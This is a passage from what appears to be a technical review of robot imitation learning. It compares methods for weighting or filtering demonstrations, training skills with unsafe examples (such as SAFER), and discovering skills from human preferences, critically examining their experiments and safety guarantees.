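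SkiP's final performance matched that of an "oracle" on five of the six tasks. The oracle used SPiRL, the method of Pertsch and colleagues, with only the expert recordings to learn from and the true reward for every task. Wang and colleagues also trained skills on the same mixture without weights, and the robot using them solved none of the six tasks, even with the same human-feedback reward. Each result comes from three training runs.

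This second comparison isolates the effect of the weights, and the difference is large. A program stood in for the human and labelled each recording as either noisy or structured. Those labels separate the random recordings from the expert ones, so the test shows that 120 labels can clean up a dataset that is half random motion. It is much weaker evidence of alignment with human intent, because the program would have labelled an expert recording structured even if the expert had slammed the microwave door. The test also didn't cover conflicting preferences, although members of a household might disagree.

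The comparisons also didn't include a filter that removes random motion without using human labels, so it remains unclear how much of the improvement required those labels.

### Weights from a reward

Before SkiP, researchers took such weights from a reward function. Siegel and colleagues, whose basic prior copies all recorded actions equally, also built a version that weights each action by an estimated advantage. To calculate it, they add the reward collected in a snippet to the estimated value of its final state, then subtract the return expected from the current policy at the snippet's starting state. The action gets a weight of 1 if the result is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. As the policy improves, the subtracted amount grows, so more actions get a weight of 0. Siegel and colleagues also tried an exponential weight, the form used in SkiP's derivation, and found no significant difference.

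A real robot arm originally took over 200 hours of training to learn to stack blocks. With advantage weights, it re-learned all seven of its block tasks from the logged data alone in less than 12 hours. In simulation, the robot also learned to bring a block to the centre or to a corner, which none of the recorded policies had tried to do.

Siegel and colleagues argue that consistent behaviour aimed at some other task does more damage than random motion, because random motion contains no pattern for the algorithm to pick up. If they are right, the kitchen test used the milder kind of contamination.

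An advantage weight reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the reward, and it applies to only one task. The same snippet can get a weight of 1 for lifting a block and 0 for stacking it. A household's objection to tilted cups applies to every task involving a cup, but it would affect the weights only if the reward for each of those tasks measured tilting.

*ARM* (2026) notes that reward functions are also hard to obtain when a robot works from camera images. *SARM* (2025) replaces them with a model that estimates how much of a task, such as folding a T-shirt, is complete, and gives more weight to snippets that the model predicts will advance the task. *ARM* objects that this needs prohibitive manual language annotation, and instead derives advantages from comparisons of relative progress. In both methods, the weights reflect someone's idea of progress. A hurried transfer covers more of the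 distance to the table in the same number of steps, so a progress weight would tend to favour it.

Amin and colleagues keep low-advantage data in training and give their model an extra input indicating whether an action's advantage is above or below a threshold. This input works much like the quality labels in π0.7. Amplifying it at run time can push the robot to the extremes of its action range and make it move aggressively, so they prefer to adjust the threshold. A very low temperature in SkiP carries a similar risk because it concentrates the skills on a few top-scoring recordings.

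### Scoring recordings by their own properties

Much recent work on robot imitation gives each recording a weight of 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it, a practice researchers call data curation. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that judge a recording by its own properties from methods that judge it by its usefulness for a target dataset or policy.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score recordings by the mutual information between states and actions:

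$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

The first term is high if the actions in the dataset vary a lot. The second is low if the state predicts the action well, which makes the behaviour easier to imitate. The method, DemInf, compresses states and actions with neural networks, estimates each step's contribution from how close its nearest neighbours are, and averages these estimates over the recording.

DemInf needs no human labels, but Hejna and colleagues checked it against expert ratings. For a dish-rack task on a real arm, operators deliberately made mistakes in half of the recordings, such as dropping an object or moving jerkily. DemInf separated the good half from the bad as well as the ratings did. In RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks with human demonstrations, filtering with DemInf improved success by 5–10%. When the real arm had to put a pen in a cup, however, training on all the data worked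 slightly better than training on the filtered half.

Hejna and colleagues base the DemInf score on the assumption that good behaviour is varied overall and predictable in any given state, not on human approval. An operator who tilts every cup the same way is very predictable. The researchers warn that DemInf may give higher scores to recordings in which the robot pauses.

Smoothness is another popular criterion. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes ranking recordings by their power spectral density, which measures how much energy a movement has at each frequency. A low total is supposed to indicate a smooth, high-quality recording. The evaluation included fine-tuning π0.5 for a daily living task on demonstrations by older adults at a retirement facility.

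Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, showed that the version of this score they evaluated doesn't measure smoothness. For a recording with *n* positions *x*(*t*), whose frequency components are *X*(*k*), a standard identity gives

$$\sum_k\|X(k)\|^2=n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|x(t)\|^2$$

Shuffling the positions doesn't change the right side, so a smooth movement and a jerky one through the same points get the same score. The score does change with length. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, ranking recordings by score gave almost the same order as ranking them by duration, with a correlation of 0.999.

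Filtering for short recordings would be a poor choice for the cups. If the 300 hurried transfers are also the shortest, keeping the shortest half of the 1,000 recordings raises the share of careless transfers from 30% to 60%. Xu and colleagues cite one project that already sorts T-shirt-folding recordings into quality tiers by duration.

Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared seven automatic metrics in a small simulation of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. Bedi damaged 40% of the recordings in a known way and did not include that information in the metrics' input. When the damage was subtle, such as shaky movement or an early cut-off, an outlier detector that used only the actions ranked a clean recording above a damaged one about 97% of the time. When the damage was a wrong action, with the gripper opening halfway to the goal, the same detector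 did so 54% of the time, close to guessing. A smoothness metric did so only 24% of the time, meaning it usually ranked the faulty recording higher.

The trained robot succeeded in 36% of attempts when the wrong actions were left in the recordings, against 63% when it learned from clean recordings only. The best metric, which compared the path of each recording with its nearest neighbours, raised success to 48%. Bedi treats these success rates as preliminary because they come from three training runs on one simple task. Bedi also chose the defects so that some would show up in the actions and others only in the path.

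Even so, the audit suggests that an automatic filter might have found much of the random motion in SkiP's kitchen data. Human labels add more when a recording looks competent. An early release is still easy to detect because the robot drops the object, but a hurried transfer that spills nothing produces no such visible failure.

### Letting the robot's own attempts decide

Some methods score a recording by what happens when a robot learns from it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) starts with recordings of successful demonstrations. Its method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on all of them and lets it attempt the task at several stages of training. A small classifier learns to tell states in successful attempts from states in failed ones, then scores the original recordings. Demo-SCORE discards recordings whose average score is below a threshold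 and trains a new policy on the rest.

The method raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts per policy. It tended to discard recordings of approaching a strawberry from above or gripping a marker pen by the edge of its cap. People can do the tasks this way, but the robot couldn't copy these movements reliably.

CUPID estimates the effect of each recording more directly. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, ask how the policy's average result would change if one recording ξ counted slightly more in training. They derive

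$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{L}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here τ is an attempt by the trained robot, *L* is the number of steps in the attempt, and *R* is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The inner term Ψ<sub>a</sub> estimates how much extra weight on one recorded step would raise the probability of an action the robot took in the attempt. A recording therefore scores well if it makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, and badly if it makes those in failed attempts more likely. This weighting is similar in form to SkiP's, but does not use people's approval of the recording.

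In one real-robot test, two thirds of the recordings showed the robot sliding a recycling bin into place, and the rest showed it picking the bin up and repositioning it. Agia and colleagues then redistributed the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the robot succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. DemInf didn't help because it rated the more varied pick-up recordings as lower quality.

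CUPID also dealt with a spurious cue. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise, but most recordings of the horizontal pull had a white background. When the background was white, the original policy often pulled horizontally even if another book lay on top, and that book fell. CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84% by removing recordings of horizontal pulls against white backgrounds. SkiP's labels very likely could not have done this, because each of those recordings was fine by itself.

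*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also estimates influence, but on how well the policy predicts a separate validation set. It reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on a real robot than methods that compare states and actions. Whoever picks the validation recordings supplies the human judgement, so a household could in principle express its wishes by choosing them.

Independent results are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues tested several selection methods, including their own implementation of CUPID, on simulated tasks with 300 successful human recordings each. None did significantly better than training on all the recordings. On the square-nut task, keeping the top 75% by CUPID's score gave 82.0% success, against 79.7% for all the data, and the uncertainty range for the difference ran from −1.5 to +6.1 points. Keeping the top 25% gave 62.8%, almost the same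 as keeping a random quarter.

They also found that one apparent improvement depended on how they measured success. Keeping only the shortest 75% of recordings seemed to raise the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7% when they reported the best of several training checkpoints, with 50 attempts each. With 200 attempts at the final checkpoint, the same three training runs had a success rate of 79.5%, compared with 80.5% when using all the data.

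These results don't refute CUPID. Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any recording hurts performance on the square-nut task, and Xu and colleagues didn't test real robots or datasets with a misleading background. Curation can also help when recordings merely vary in quality. When a real robot arm had to tie a rope in a figure-of-eight pattern, CUPID improved success by 38%. Agia and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the data and the task, and suggest that it may be largest for complex tasks that demand precision.

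Filtering also poses a difficulty for a reusable skill library, because a recording that hurts one task may contain the only example of a movement that another task needs. Chen and colleagues warn that their filter may narrow the range of situations the policy can handle, and recommend it for the final stage of training on a task, not for pretraining on broad data.

### Approval and success

Chen and colleagues argue against relying on people to define quality, since human standards don't always match what a robot can do. Agia and colleagues support this with evidence that policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well as or better than those trained on DemInf's, even though DemInf selected the recordings with the highest human quality ratings.

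That is a good argument against using human ratings to predict success. People can't easily tell which grasp a robot will be able to copy, and few households care which side it approaches a strawberry from. But someone who says whether they want their cup tilted is stating a preference rather than predicting success, so successful deliveries can't prove them wrong. SkiP's labels could record such preferences, though the kitchen test didn't include any.

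Outcome-based curation can also account for unwanted side effects if the people who mark each attempt as a success or failure count them as failures. This may take less labelling, as CUPID used only 25 attempts per real-robot task, compared with SkiP's 120 labels. But the people marking the attempts can only count accidents that happen during them. If a hurried transfer spills 3% of the time and they look only for spills, about 47% of tests with 25 hurried transfers will contain no spill (0.97<sup>25</sup>), and every transfer in those tests will count as a success.

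## Training skills on examples of what not to do

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) argue in *SAFER* that training a robot's skills only on safe recordings can backfire. If a household deletes every recording in which its robot spilled, dropped or bumped into something, unsafe actions become *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a generative model's outputs for such actions are unreliable. The model may still give unsafe actions a high likelihood, and a robot that reuses the model will then try them.

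Probabilities add up to one, so when training raises the probability of careful transfers, it lowers the probability of everything else in the same situation. If 700 careful transfers all start from the same worktop, a flexible model will rarely tilt the cup there. Problems arise with a taller cup or in a different kitchen, where the model has to extrapolate and was never trained to treat tilting differently from any other movement.

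### Unfamiliar doesn't mean unlikely

The evidence Slack and colleagues cite comes from models trained on pictures. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. The model had learned how neighbouring pixels relate, which has little to do with what a picture shows.

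Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest as an explanation that typical data need not lie where the density is highest. A standard bell curve in 100 dimensions is densest at zero, yet almost every sample from it lies about 10 units away. An input near zero would therefore get a higher density than any real sample. A robot arm's action consists of only a handful of numbers, so this effect should be weaker for actions than for images.

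Slack and colleagues also checked robot actions directly, using held-out data from a simulated grasping task. PARROT, the invertible prior over actions by Singh and colleagues, assigned high likelihoods to unsafe actions even though it was trained only on safe, successful recordings. When Slack and colleagues instead trained PARROT on all actions from successful recordings, including unsafe ones, success fell and violations rose.

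### Pushing unsafe actions down

SAFER uses the same kind of invertible function as PARROT, called a *normalising flow*. It is a chain of simple reversible steps that reshapes a bell curve into the distribution of recorded actions. In SAFER's version, each step leaves some of the numbers in a vector unchanged and uses them to calculate how far to stretch and shift the others. To reverse a step, the program recalculates the stretch and shift from the unchanged numbers, then subtracts the shift and divides by the stretch.

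SAFER adds a *safety variable* *c*, a vector of eight numbers that a second network infers from the last 16 camera images. Slack and colleagues point out that a robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot, so whether a movement is safe depends on the context. Earlier images can also show an obstacle that the current one doesn't. The flow then computes the action as *a* = *f*(*z*; *s*, *c*).

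Training needs a label on every recorded action that marks it as a safety violation or not. With Λ for the recent images, the objective is

$$\max\;\mathbb E_{c\sim q(c\mid\Lambda)}\big[\log p(a\mid s,c)-\lambda\log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s,c)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c\mid\Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The first term raises the likelihood of safe actions, the second lowers the likelihood of unsafe ones, and the KL term keeps the distribution of *c* close to a bell curve. Slack and colleagues call this a contrastive objective.

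A simplified case with a few distinct movements shows what the objective does. For one situation and one value of *c*, let *g*(*a*) be the share of the safe recordings that show movement *a*, and *b*(*a*) its share of the unsafe ones. The first two terms become

$$\sum_a\big[g(a)-\lambda\,b(a)\big]\log p(a)$$

If *g*(*a*) − λ*b*(*a*) is positive for every *a*, the best model is *p*(*a*) = (*g*(*a*) − λ*b*(*a*))/(1 − λ). Suppose hurried transfers make up 90% of the unsafe recordings and 20% of the safe ones, where they were counted as safe because nothing spilled. Filtering out the unsafe recordings would leave their share at 20%. The contrastive objective lowers it to 12% at λ = 0.1, but Slack and colleagues tried only λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.00001, which leave it at practically 20%.

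If a movement appears only among the unsafe recordings, its bracket is negative, and the objective grows without limit as the movement's probability approaches zero. The method therefore strongly suppresses movements that are always unsafe in a given context, but only weakly suppresses careless ones that usually end well. This makes *c* essential, because if it separates pots from sponges, dropping a pot becomes a movement with only unsafe examples. When Slack and colleagues tested the method without *c* on two tasks, the robot never exceeded 10% success and its violations were high.

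The lack of a limit also makes training unstable. Slack and colleagues derive their objective from a constraint on how often an unsafe action may exceed a set likelihood. They first replace the constraint with a penalty on the average likelihood of unsafe actions, then replace the likelihood with its logarithm, which allows the term to grow without limit. Because log *x* is always smaller than *x*, the second replacement also means the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the original problem, although they claim it is. To keep training under control, they clip large updates and freeze the unsafe term if it starts to diverge.

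### Fencing in z

When the robot reuses the flow on a new task, a high-level policy chooses *z* and could choose one that decodes into an unsafe action. SAFER therefore restricts each component of *z* to between −η and η. Values near zero are the most probable under the bell curve, so they should decode into safe actions if training has worked.

To find η, Slack and colleagues run each recorded action backwards through the flow to get its *z*. They start with a very wide range and collect the safe and unsafe actions inside it. From these they draw a sample with the permitted share of unsafe actions, set η to the largest component of any *z* in the sample, and repeat until the range stops changing. As an invented example, suppose at most 15% of the actions may be unsafe. A range of ±2 containing 8,000 safe and 2,000 unsafe actions would be too wide, because 20% are unsafe. A range of ±1.5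 containing 6,000 safe and 900 unsafe actions would meet the limit, at 13%.

Slack and colleagues used a ceiling of 15% in their main experiment. When they varied it on one task, a much tighter range reduced violations but left the robot unable to do it.

### The grasping test

The tasks imitate the game Operation, in which players lift objects out of openings without touching the sides. Slack and colleagues built 40 simulated versions, each with an object in a box, and counted a violation whenever the robot's arm touched the box. A scripted controller with added random noise supplied a million steps of training data. They evaluated SAFER on six of the harder tasks, but they don't say in their description of the set-up whether the training data excluded those six.

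On each evaluation task, a new high-level policy trained for 50,000 steps. Its reward was 1 for extracting the object and −1 for every step before that, with no penalty for touching the box. The table compares SAFER with PARROT and with soft actor-critic trained from scratch. Violation counts are totals over training, with standard deviations.

| Task | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER | Violations, no prior | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER |
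|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 21.0% | 2,045 ± 236 | 6,332 ± 3,026 | 610 ± 184 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 87.4% | 876 ± 117 | 307 ± 291 | 51 ± 61 |
| 3 | 25.7% | 89.3% | 1,055 ± 216 | 13 ± 21 | 10 ± 14 |
| 4 | 16.1% | 28.1% | 2,736 ± 147 | 541 ± 461 | 455 ± 470 |
| 5 | 33.9% | 54.4% | 2,188 ± 405 | 2,414 ± 314 | 1,707 ± 292 |
| 6 | 6.3% | 83.3% | 756 ± 293 | 932 ± 844 | 7 ± 9 |

In tasks 1, 5 and 6, PARROT had more violations than learning with no prior, even though its prior came only from safe successes. The gap is clear in task 1 but within the spread of results in the other two. The comparison is also slightly biased against PARROT, because the robot without a prior may have touched the box less often only because it seldom reached it. That robot succeeded in 2.3% of attempts at task 6 and in none at the others.

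SAFER had the fewest violations in all six tasks and the highest success rates. Its advantage over PARROT is large in tasks 1 and 6 but negligible in tasks 3 and 4, given the spread. But it still touched the box 1,707 times in task 5, about once every 29 steps, and succeeded in only 21% of attempts at task 1.

Slack and colleagues also tested a version of PARROT with the safety variable but without the unsafe examples. It had more violations than SAFER in every task, with 5,929 in task 1. This is good evidence that the unsafe examples matter, although some of the difference may come from SAFER's limit on *z*, since Slack and colleagues don't describe one for PARROT.

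A robot that drew 90% of its actions directly from SAFER's prior, and the rest from a policy learning from scratch, had more violations in all six tasks than a robot that learned with no prior. The prior alone evidently doesn't keep the robot safe, so much of SAFER's safety must come from the limit on *z*, the trained choice of *z*, or both.

### Testing the guarantee

Slack and colleagues offer a proof that some η exists for which every permitted *z* decodes into a safe action in every state. Any policy trained to choose only from those values of *z* would then be safe, whatever its reward.

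The proof assumes that every state offers a safe action, but a robot whose grip on a full cup has already slipped may not have one. It also assumes that the prior is optimal and makes every safe action far more likely than any unsafe one. However, the training objective has no optimum because it can grow without limit, and Slack and colleagues deliberately prevent training from increasing it indefinitely.

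Even if both assumptions hold, the proof has a gap. An unlikely action need not have a *z* far from zero, because its likelihood also depends on how much the flow stretches space around it. Suppose the recordings show a robot going around a glass equally often on the left and the right, and going straight ahead would knock the glass over. If a single number sets the direction, a continuous, invertible flow must map the middle of the bell curve to the middle of the actions, so *z* = 0 means straight ahead. The flow can still make the collision very unlikely by stretching a tiny range of *z* across the whole gap between left and right, but any range around zero, however narrow, includes the collision.

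In practice, SAFER provides a measured upper limit on the violation rate rather than a guarantee, and a 15% limit is loose. If each of 20 actions independently had a 15% chance of touching the box, only about 4% of attempts would avoid it entirely. Every method in the experiment, including PARROT in task 1, had fewer than 7,500 violations, which is 15% of the 50,000 steps.

The ceiling also comes from recorded data, so it holds on a new task only if the data cover the situations the robot meets there. Slack and colleagues sampled random actions from SAFER on the evaluation tasks and found the ceilings well calibrated, but those tasks came from the same family of boxes and objects as the training data. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, find more generally that the available demonstrations often limit methods that learn a safe region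 from recorded data. They propose letting a robot collect its own data without a task, but that moves some of the risk into data collection unless the robot does this in simulation.

### Where bad examples can come from

Slack and colleagues concede that SAFER may struggle when no one has recordings of unsafe behavior or a way to simulate it. Researchers should not cause real harm to collect these examples, such as by having a robot spill hot tea on a guest.

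Simulation is the safest source of these examples, and SAFER's data came from it. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates simulated failures together with actions that recover from them. A model trained on these examples improved the performance of three VLAs by up to 22.6% on average across several simulated tasks. But a simulator only detects the harms its programmers thought of. SAFER's simulator counted contact with the box as a violation because Slack and colleagues had defined it as one.

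Ordinary data collection also produces failures, which laboratories usually throw away. For *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), Park, Yoon and colleagues recorded 450 remote-controlled attempts to insert plugs in simulation, of which 218 failed. Such failures take little extra work to collect, but they seldom include the worst accidents. Researchers could stage some of those safely with stand-ins, such as an unbreakable cup of cold water or a doll in the cot, if the stand-ins look enough like the real thing on the robot's camera.

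Robots can also supply their own failures. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) let a pretrained VLA attempt tasks and kept the failed attempts, so no one had to guess in advance how it would fail. A record of a person correcting a robot is even more informative. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) pairs the action the robot was about to take with the one the person chose, and reports particularly strong gains in robustness to noisy data.

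### What newer methods do with failures

Adding failures to the training data as if they were good demonstrations makes robots worse. In *CARF*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026) found that this cut success by 13% to 30% on five tasks. Labelling the failures doesn't always prevent this. When Park and colleagues gave π0 the failed attempts along with an input that marked success or failure, its success rate at inserting plugs fell from 48% to 30%.

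Most of a failed attempt may be fine, so CARF, a method from Zhao and colleagues, evaluates attempts in stretches of 16 actions. It trains a network to predict how far the task has progressed. The robot learns to imitate stretches where predicted progress clearly rises and to avoid those where it falls. CARF discards ambiguous stretches.

CARF also deals with the instability that Slack and colleagues had to suppress by freezing a term. With *L*<sub>useful</sub> and *L*<sub>fatal</sub> for the model's average error in reproducing each kind of stretch, the part of the loss that pushes the model away from failure is

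$$\lambda_2\,\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{useful}}-L_{\text{fatal}}\big)$$

As long as the model reproduces fatal stretches more accurately than useful ones, this term raises its error on the fatal ones. The term falls to zero once that error exceeds the error on useful stretches. A real robot hanging a mug on a stand succeeded 50% of the time when trained only on successful demonstrations, and 85% when trained on 100 successes and 26 failed attempts. Only imitating the useful stretches gave 70% and only avoiding the fatal ones gave 60%, so both contributed. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts.

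Other researchers also limit the influence of bad examples or balance them with good ones. *FAR* (2026) warns that negative feedback alone can easily destabilise a policy, and pairs each failed action with a better alternative. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, train a policy to stay close to expert behaviour and far from undesirable behaviour, measuring both by KL divergence. If *d* is how often the robot takes each action in each state, *E* and *B* are the same frequencies for experts and bad examples, and α is the weight on the bad examples, such an objective has the form

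$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,E)-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,B)=(1-\alpha)\sum d\log d-\sum d\log E+\alpha\sum d\log B$$

The last two sums are linear in *d*, so only the first adds curvature. It curves upwards when α is less than 1, which gives the problem a single valley that training can descend reliably. Hoang and colleagues prove that their objective has this property when the expert demonstrations outweigh the bad ones.

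Zheng and colleagues train one action generator on successes and another on failures, which avoids a negative training loss. At run time, they subtract α(1 − cos θ) times the failure generator's output from the success generator's output, where θ is the angle between the two. Successful and failed attempts often start with the same reach towards the object, so the angle there is small and the correction is close to zero. On a real arm, success at picking up a cube rose from 50% to 92% over 50 attempts. But the correction can be too strong. In simulation, raising α from 1 to 5 lowered success at stacking cubes from 84.7% to 76.0%.

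Park and colleagues' approach may be more practical for a reusable skill library because the failures don't alter the skills themselves. They train the low-level skills only on successes and use the failures to teach a planner which sequence of subgoals is likely to reach the goal before something irrecoverable happens. The method succeeded at inserting plugs 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a similar planner trained without failures. A household could in principle add new bad examples to such a planner without retraining every skill, but the planner can only choose among the skills available, so it couldn't keep a cup level if every recorded way of carrying one tilts it.

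All of these newer results measure whether the robot finished the task, not whether it did anything unsafe. Because CARF scores progress, it would probably favour hurried transfers, as progress weights do.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, do count safety violations, and their method is the closest successor to SAFER. They take the skill model from SPiRL and train a network to predict whether running skill *z* in state *s* will cause a violation within ten steps. Violations are rare in their data, and a skill that ended safely may still have come close to one. They therefore treat skills that ended safely as unlabelled, estimate what share of them is unsafe, and correct the training loss for that share. To choose a skill, the robot draws 512 candidates, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, draws new candidates similar to those,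 and repeats this for six rounds.

Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, where a violation meant falling over or hitting the head on the ground. Their main score divides the reward per step by the total number of violations. The method scored best on three robots, although its lead on the humanoid was only 0.72 to 0.71 over three runs. On the four-legged "ant" it came second, with 23.5 against 28.7. They didn't include SAFER in the comparison. Their robot also receives a signal whenever it violates safety on the new task and keeps updating its risk predictor, whereas SAFER relies entirely on labels from earlier recordings.

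## Building skills from preferences and reusing them without a safety signal

Filtering recordings and training on failures both require somebody to have already recorded the robot at work and judged the results. Preferences can also shape skills from the start, either while a robot invents its own behaviours or when people with different goals compare what it has done. The practical test for such skills is a new task whose reward ignores safety. If a robot learned to carry cups level because people preferred it, and the new task rewards only the number of cups delivered, the household still needs the robot to carry them level.

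### Skills that a robot invents

*Skill discovery* needs no recordings and no task. The robot draws a value of *z*, acts on it, and earns a reward if different values of *z* lead to clearly different behaviour. After enough practice, *z* can be used to select from a set of behaviours that nobody demonstrated or checked. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, by Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, gives the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back.

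Their method, HaSD, uses a diversity reward from earlier work:

$$r^{\text{div}}=\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z$$

A network φ turns each state into a point in the same space as *z*, and the reward measures how far the step from *s* to *s'* moved in the direction of *z*. If *z* points east, a step east earns a positive reward, a step north earns zero and a step west earns a negative reward. To stop φ from inflating the reward, training keeps the points for any two states no further apart than a chosen distance between those states. HaSD uses ordinary distance. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead learns a distance that is larger for changes the robot's current skills can't easily bring about, which pushes the robot towards harder behaviours such as moving objects.

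Adding up the diversity reward over a whole attempt shows why it is a poor guide to safety:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top}z=\big(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\big)^{\top}z$$

Everything between the first and last state cancels out, though only approximately in practice because training discounts later rewards. A route through a hazard receives as much reward as a route around it that ends in the same place, and when time is short the direct route usually gets further.

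HaSD therefore adds a reward model trained on people's comparisons of short clips:

$$r^{\text{HaSD}}=\alpha\,r^{\text{pref}}+r^{\text{div}}$$

α is the weight on human preference and is unrelated to the penalty weight in SPiRL. The robot first practises with α at zero, because its early movements are too aimless for comparisons to reveal much. Rounds of comparisons then alternate with practice, so if the robot discovers a new way of carrying a cup, people can object to it in the next round.

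A high α gives better-behaved skills but fewer kinds of them, and finding a good value by trial and error would take many human labels. The researchers also trained a version that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the balance after training. It worked for values between those used in training but failed outside their range.

The preference reward scores the whole movement because an earlier method had scored only its destination. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023), by the same three researchers, used comparisons to find regions that people liked and then trained the robot to reach goals inside them. When the researchers tested this method against HaSD, the robot trained with the earlier method reached safe goals but sometimes took undesirable routes. In a kitchen, such a robot would learn to put cups on the table but not to keep them level on the way.

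### A task with hidden hazards

The most direct test of reuse took place in a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. Preference labels came from a simulated human, a program whose known scoring rule favored paths that went far from the start and avoided the hazards. After learning its skills, the robot had to travel between random points. A high-level policy chose a new skill at every step, with a reward only for reaching the goal and no information about the hazards.

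| How the robot learned its skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making skills easy to tell apart, no preferences | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| Diversity reward alone | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preference reward first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| True scoring rule first, then diversity | 75.6% | 9.5 |

Compared with the diversity reward alone, HaSD cut the cost by 44% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point, so some of the preference clearly carried over. Putting alignment first reduced the cost further, but the robot missed almost a third of its goals, probably because its skills covered too little of the room. Training on the true scoring rule instead of labels gave a higher cost, 9.5, so a more accurate reward did not by itself make the reused skills safer.

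The scoring rule makes HaSD's remaining cost less surprising. The rule adds the robot's distance from the start to the length of its latest step, then subtracts 1 if the robot is in a hazardous area. This penalizes hazards but doesn't forbid them, and HaSD multiplies the penalty by an α of 0.2. Suppose the reward model has learned the rule exactly and *z* has length 1. Crossing a hazard in two steps then incurs a penalty of 0.4. If going around would leave the robot half a unit short, crossing gains 0.5 in diversity reward, and the bonus for distance adds to that, so the robot would learn to cross.

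The benefit also depends on the number of labels. With 40 comparisons, the skills were about as poorly aligned as those learned from the diversity reward alone. To test real human answers, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour, trained a reward model on them, and used it in place of the simulated human. The resulting skills were similar in quality, although the answers were noisier. But these annotators knew the task well, and they judged still images of paths on a flat map. People in a household would have to judge how a robot arm handles a full cup, which is harder to see at a glance.

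Results on more complex simulated robots were mixed. In a room with hazards, the diversity reward failed to produce a useful range of skills for a car and two four-legged robots, so HaSD relied mostly on the preference reward. In another room, the simulated human preferred paths that pushed a box far from its starting point. There, every robot tested moved the box over more of the floor with HaSD than with the diversity reward alone.

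### Constraints written in advance

A limit would avoid trading safety for distance. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* describes an earlier approach, safety-aware skill discovery, in which users define constraints before training and a *safety critic* discourages skills that would break them. The safety critic is a network that estimates whether an action will later lead to a violation.

*Learning to be Safe* (2020) shows how to train and reuse such a critic. The robot first practises where failures do little harm, such as in simulation or while moving slowly. When the robot then learns a new task, the critic restricts both its choice of actions and the updates to its policy. Because a separate network provides the safety signal, the skills themselves don't have to encode it.

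*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) brings the idea to skill discovery on physical robots. Its method, URSA, estimates the total future cost *C*(*s*, *z*) of running skill *z* from state *s* and requires

$$C(s,z)\le 0\quad\text{for every skill }z$$

For a walking robot, the cost might come from falling over. Unlike HaSD's α, this condition doesn't let a skill make up for a fall by travelling further. *SLIM* (2024) uses several critics to combine rewards for useful, diverse and safe manipulation, so researchers need to do little balancing by hand.

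Hussonnois and his co-authors object that written constraints cover only what their author thought of, whereas a person watching the robot can react to a danger that nobody foresaw. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but their main experiments don't test it. The simulated human applied a fixed hazard rule that the researchers had written in advance, so it could not respond to a new kind of danger.

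A constraint is probably better for preventing falls and collisions, because sensors can detect them and almost everyone wants to avoid them. Preferences are more useful for matters such as how to carry a cup, where the household may recognise bad behaviour more easily than it can define it.

### Naming behaviours instead of comparing them

Comparisons are less useful when a robot has many kinds of skill. Asking whether opening a drawer is better than wiping a table reveals little if the household wants both. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) instead asks people to name the behaviour in a clip or mark it as irrelevant, which it calls semantic labelling.

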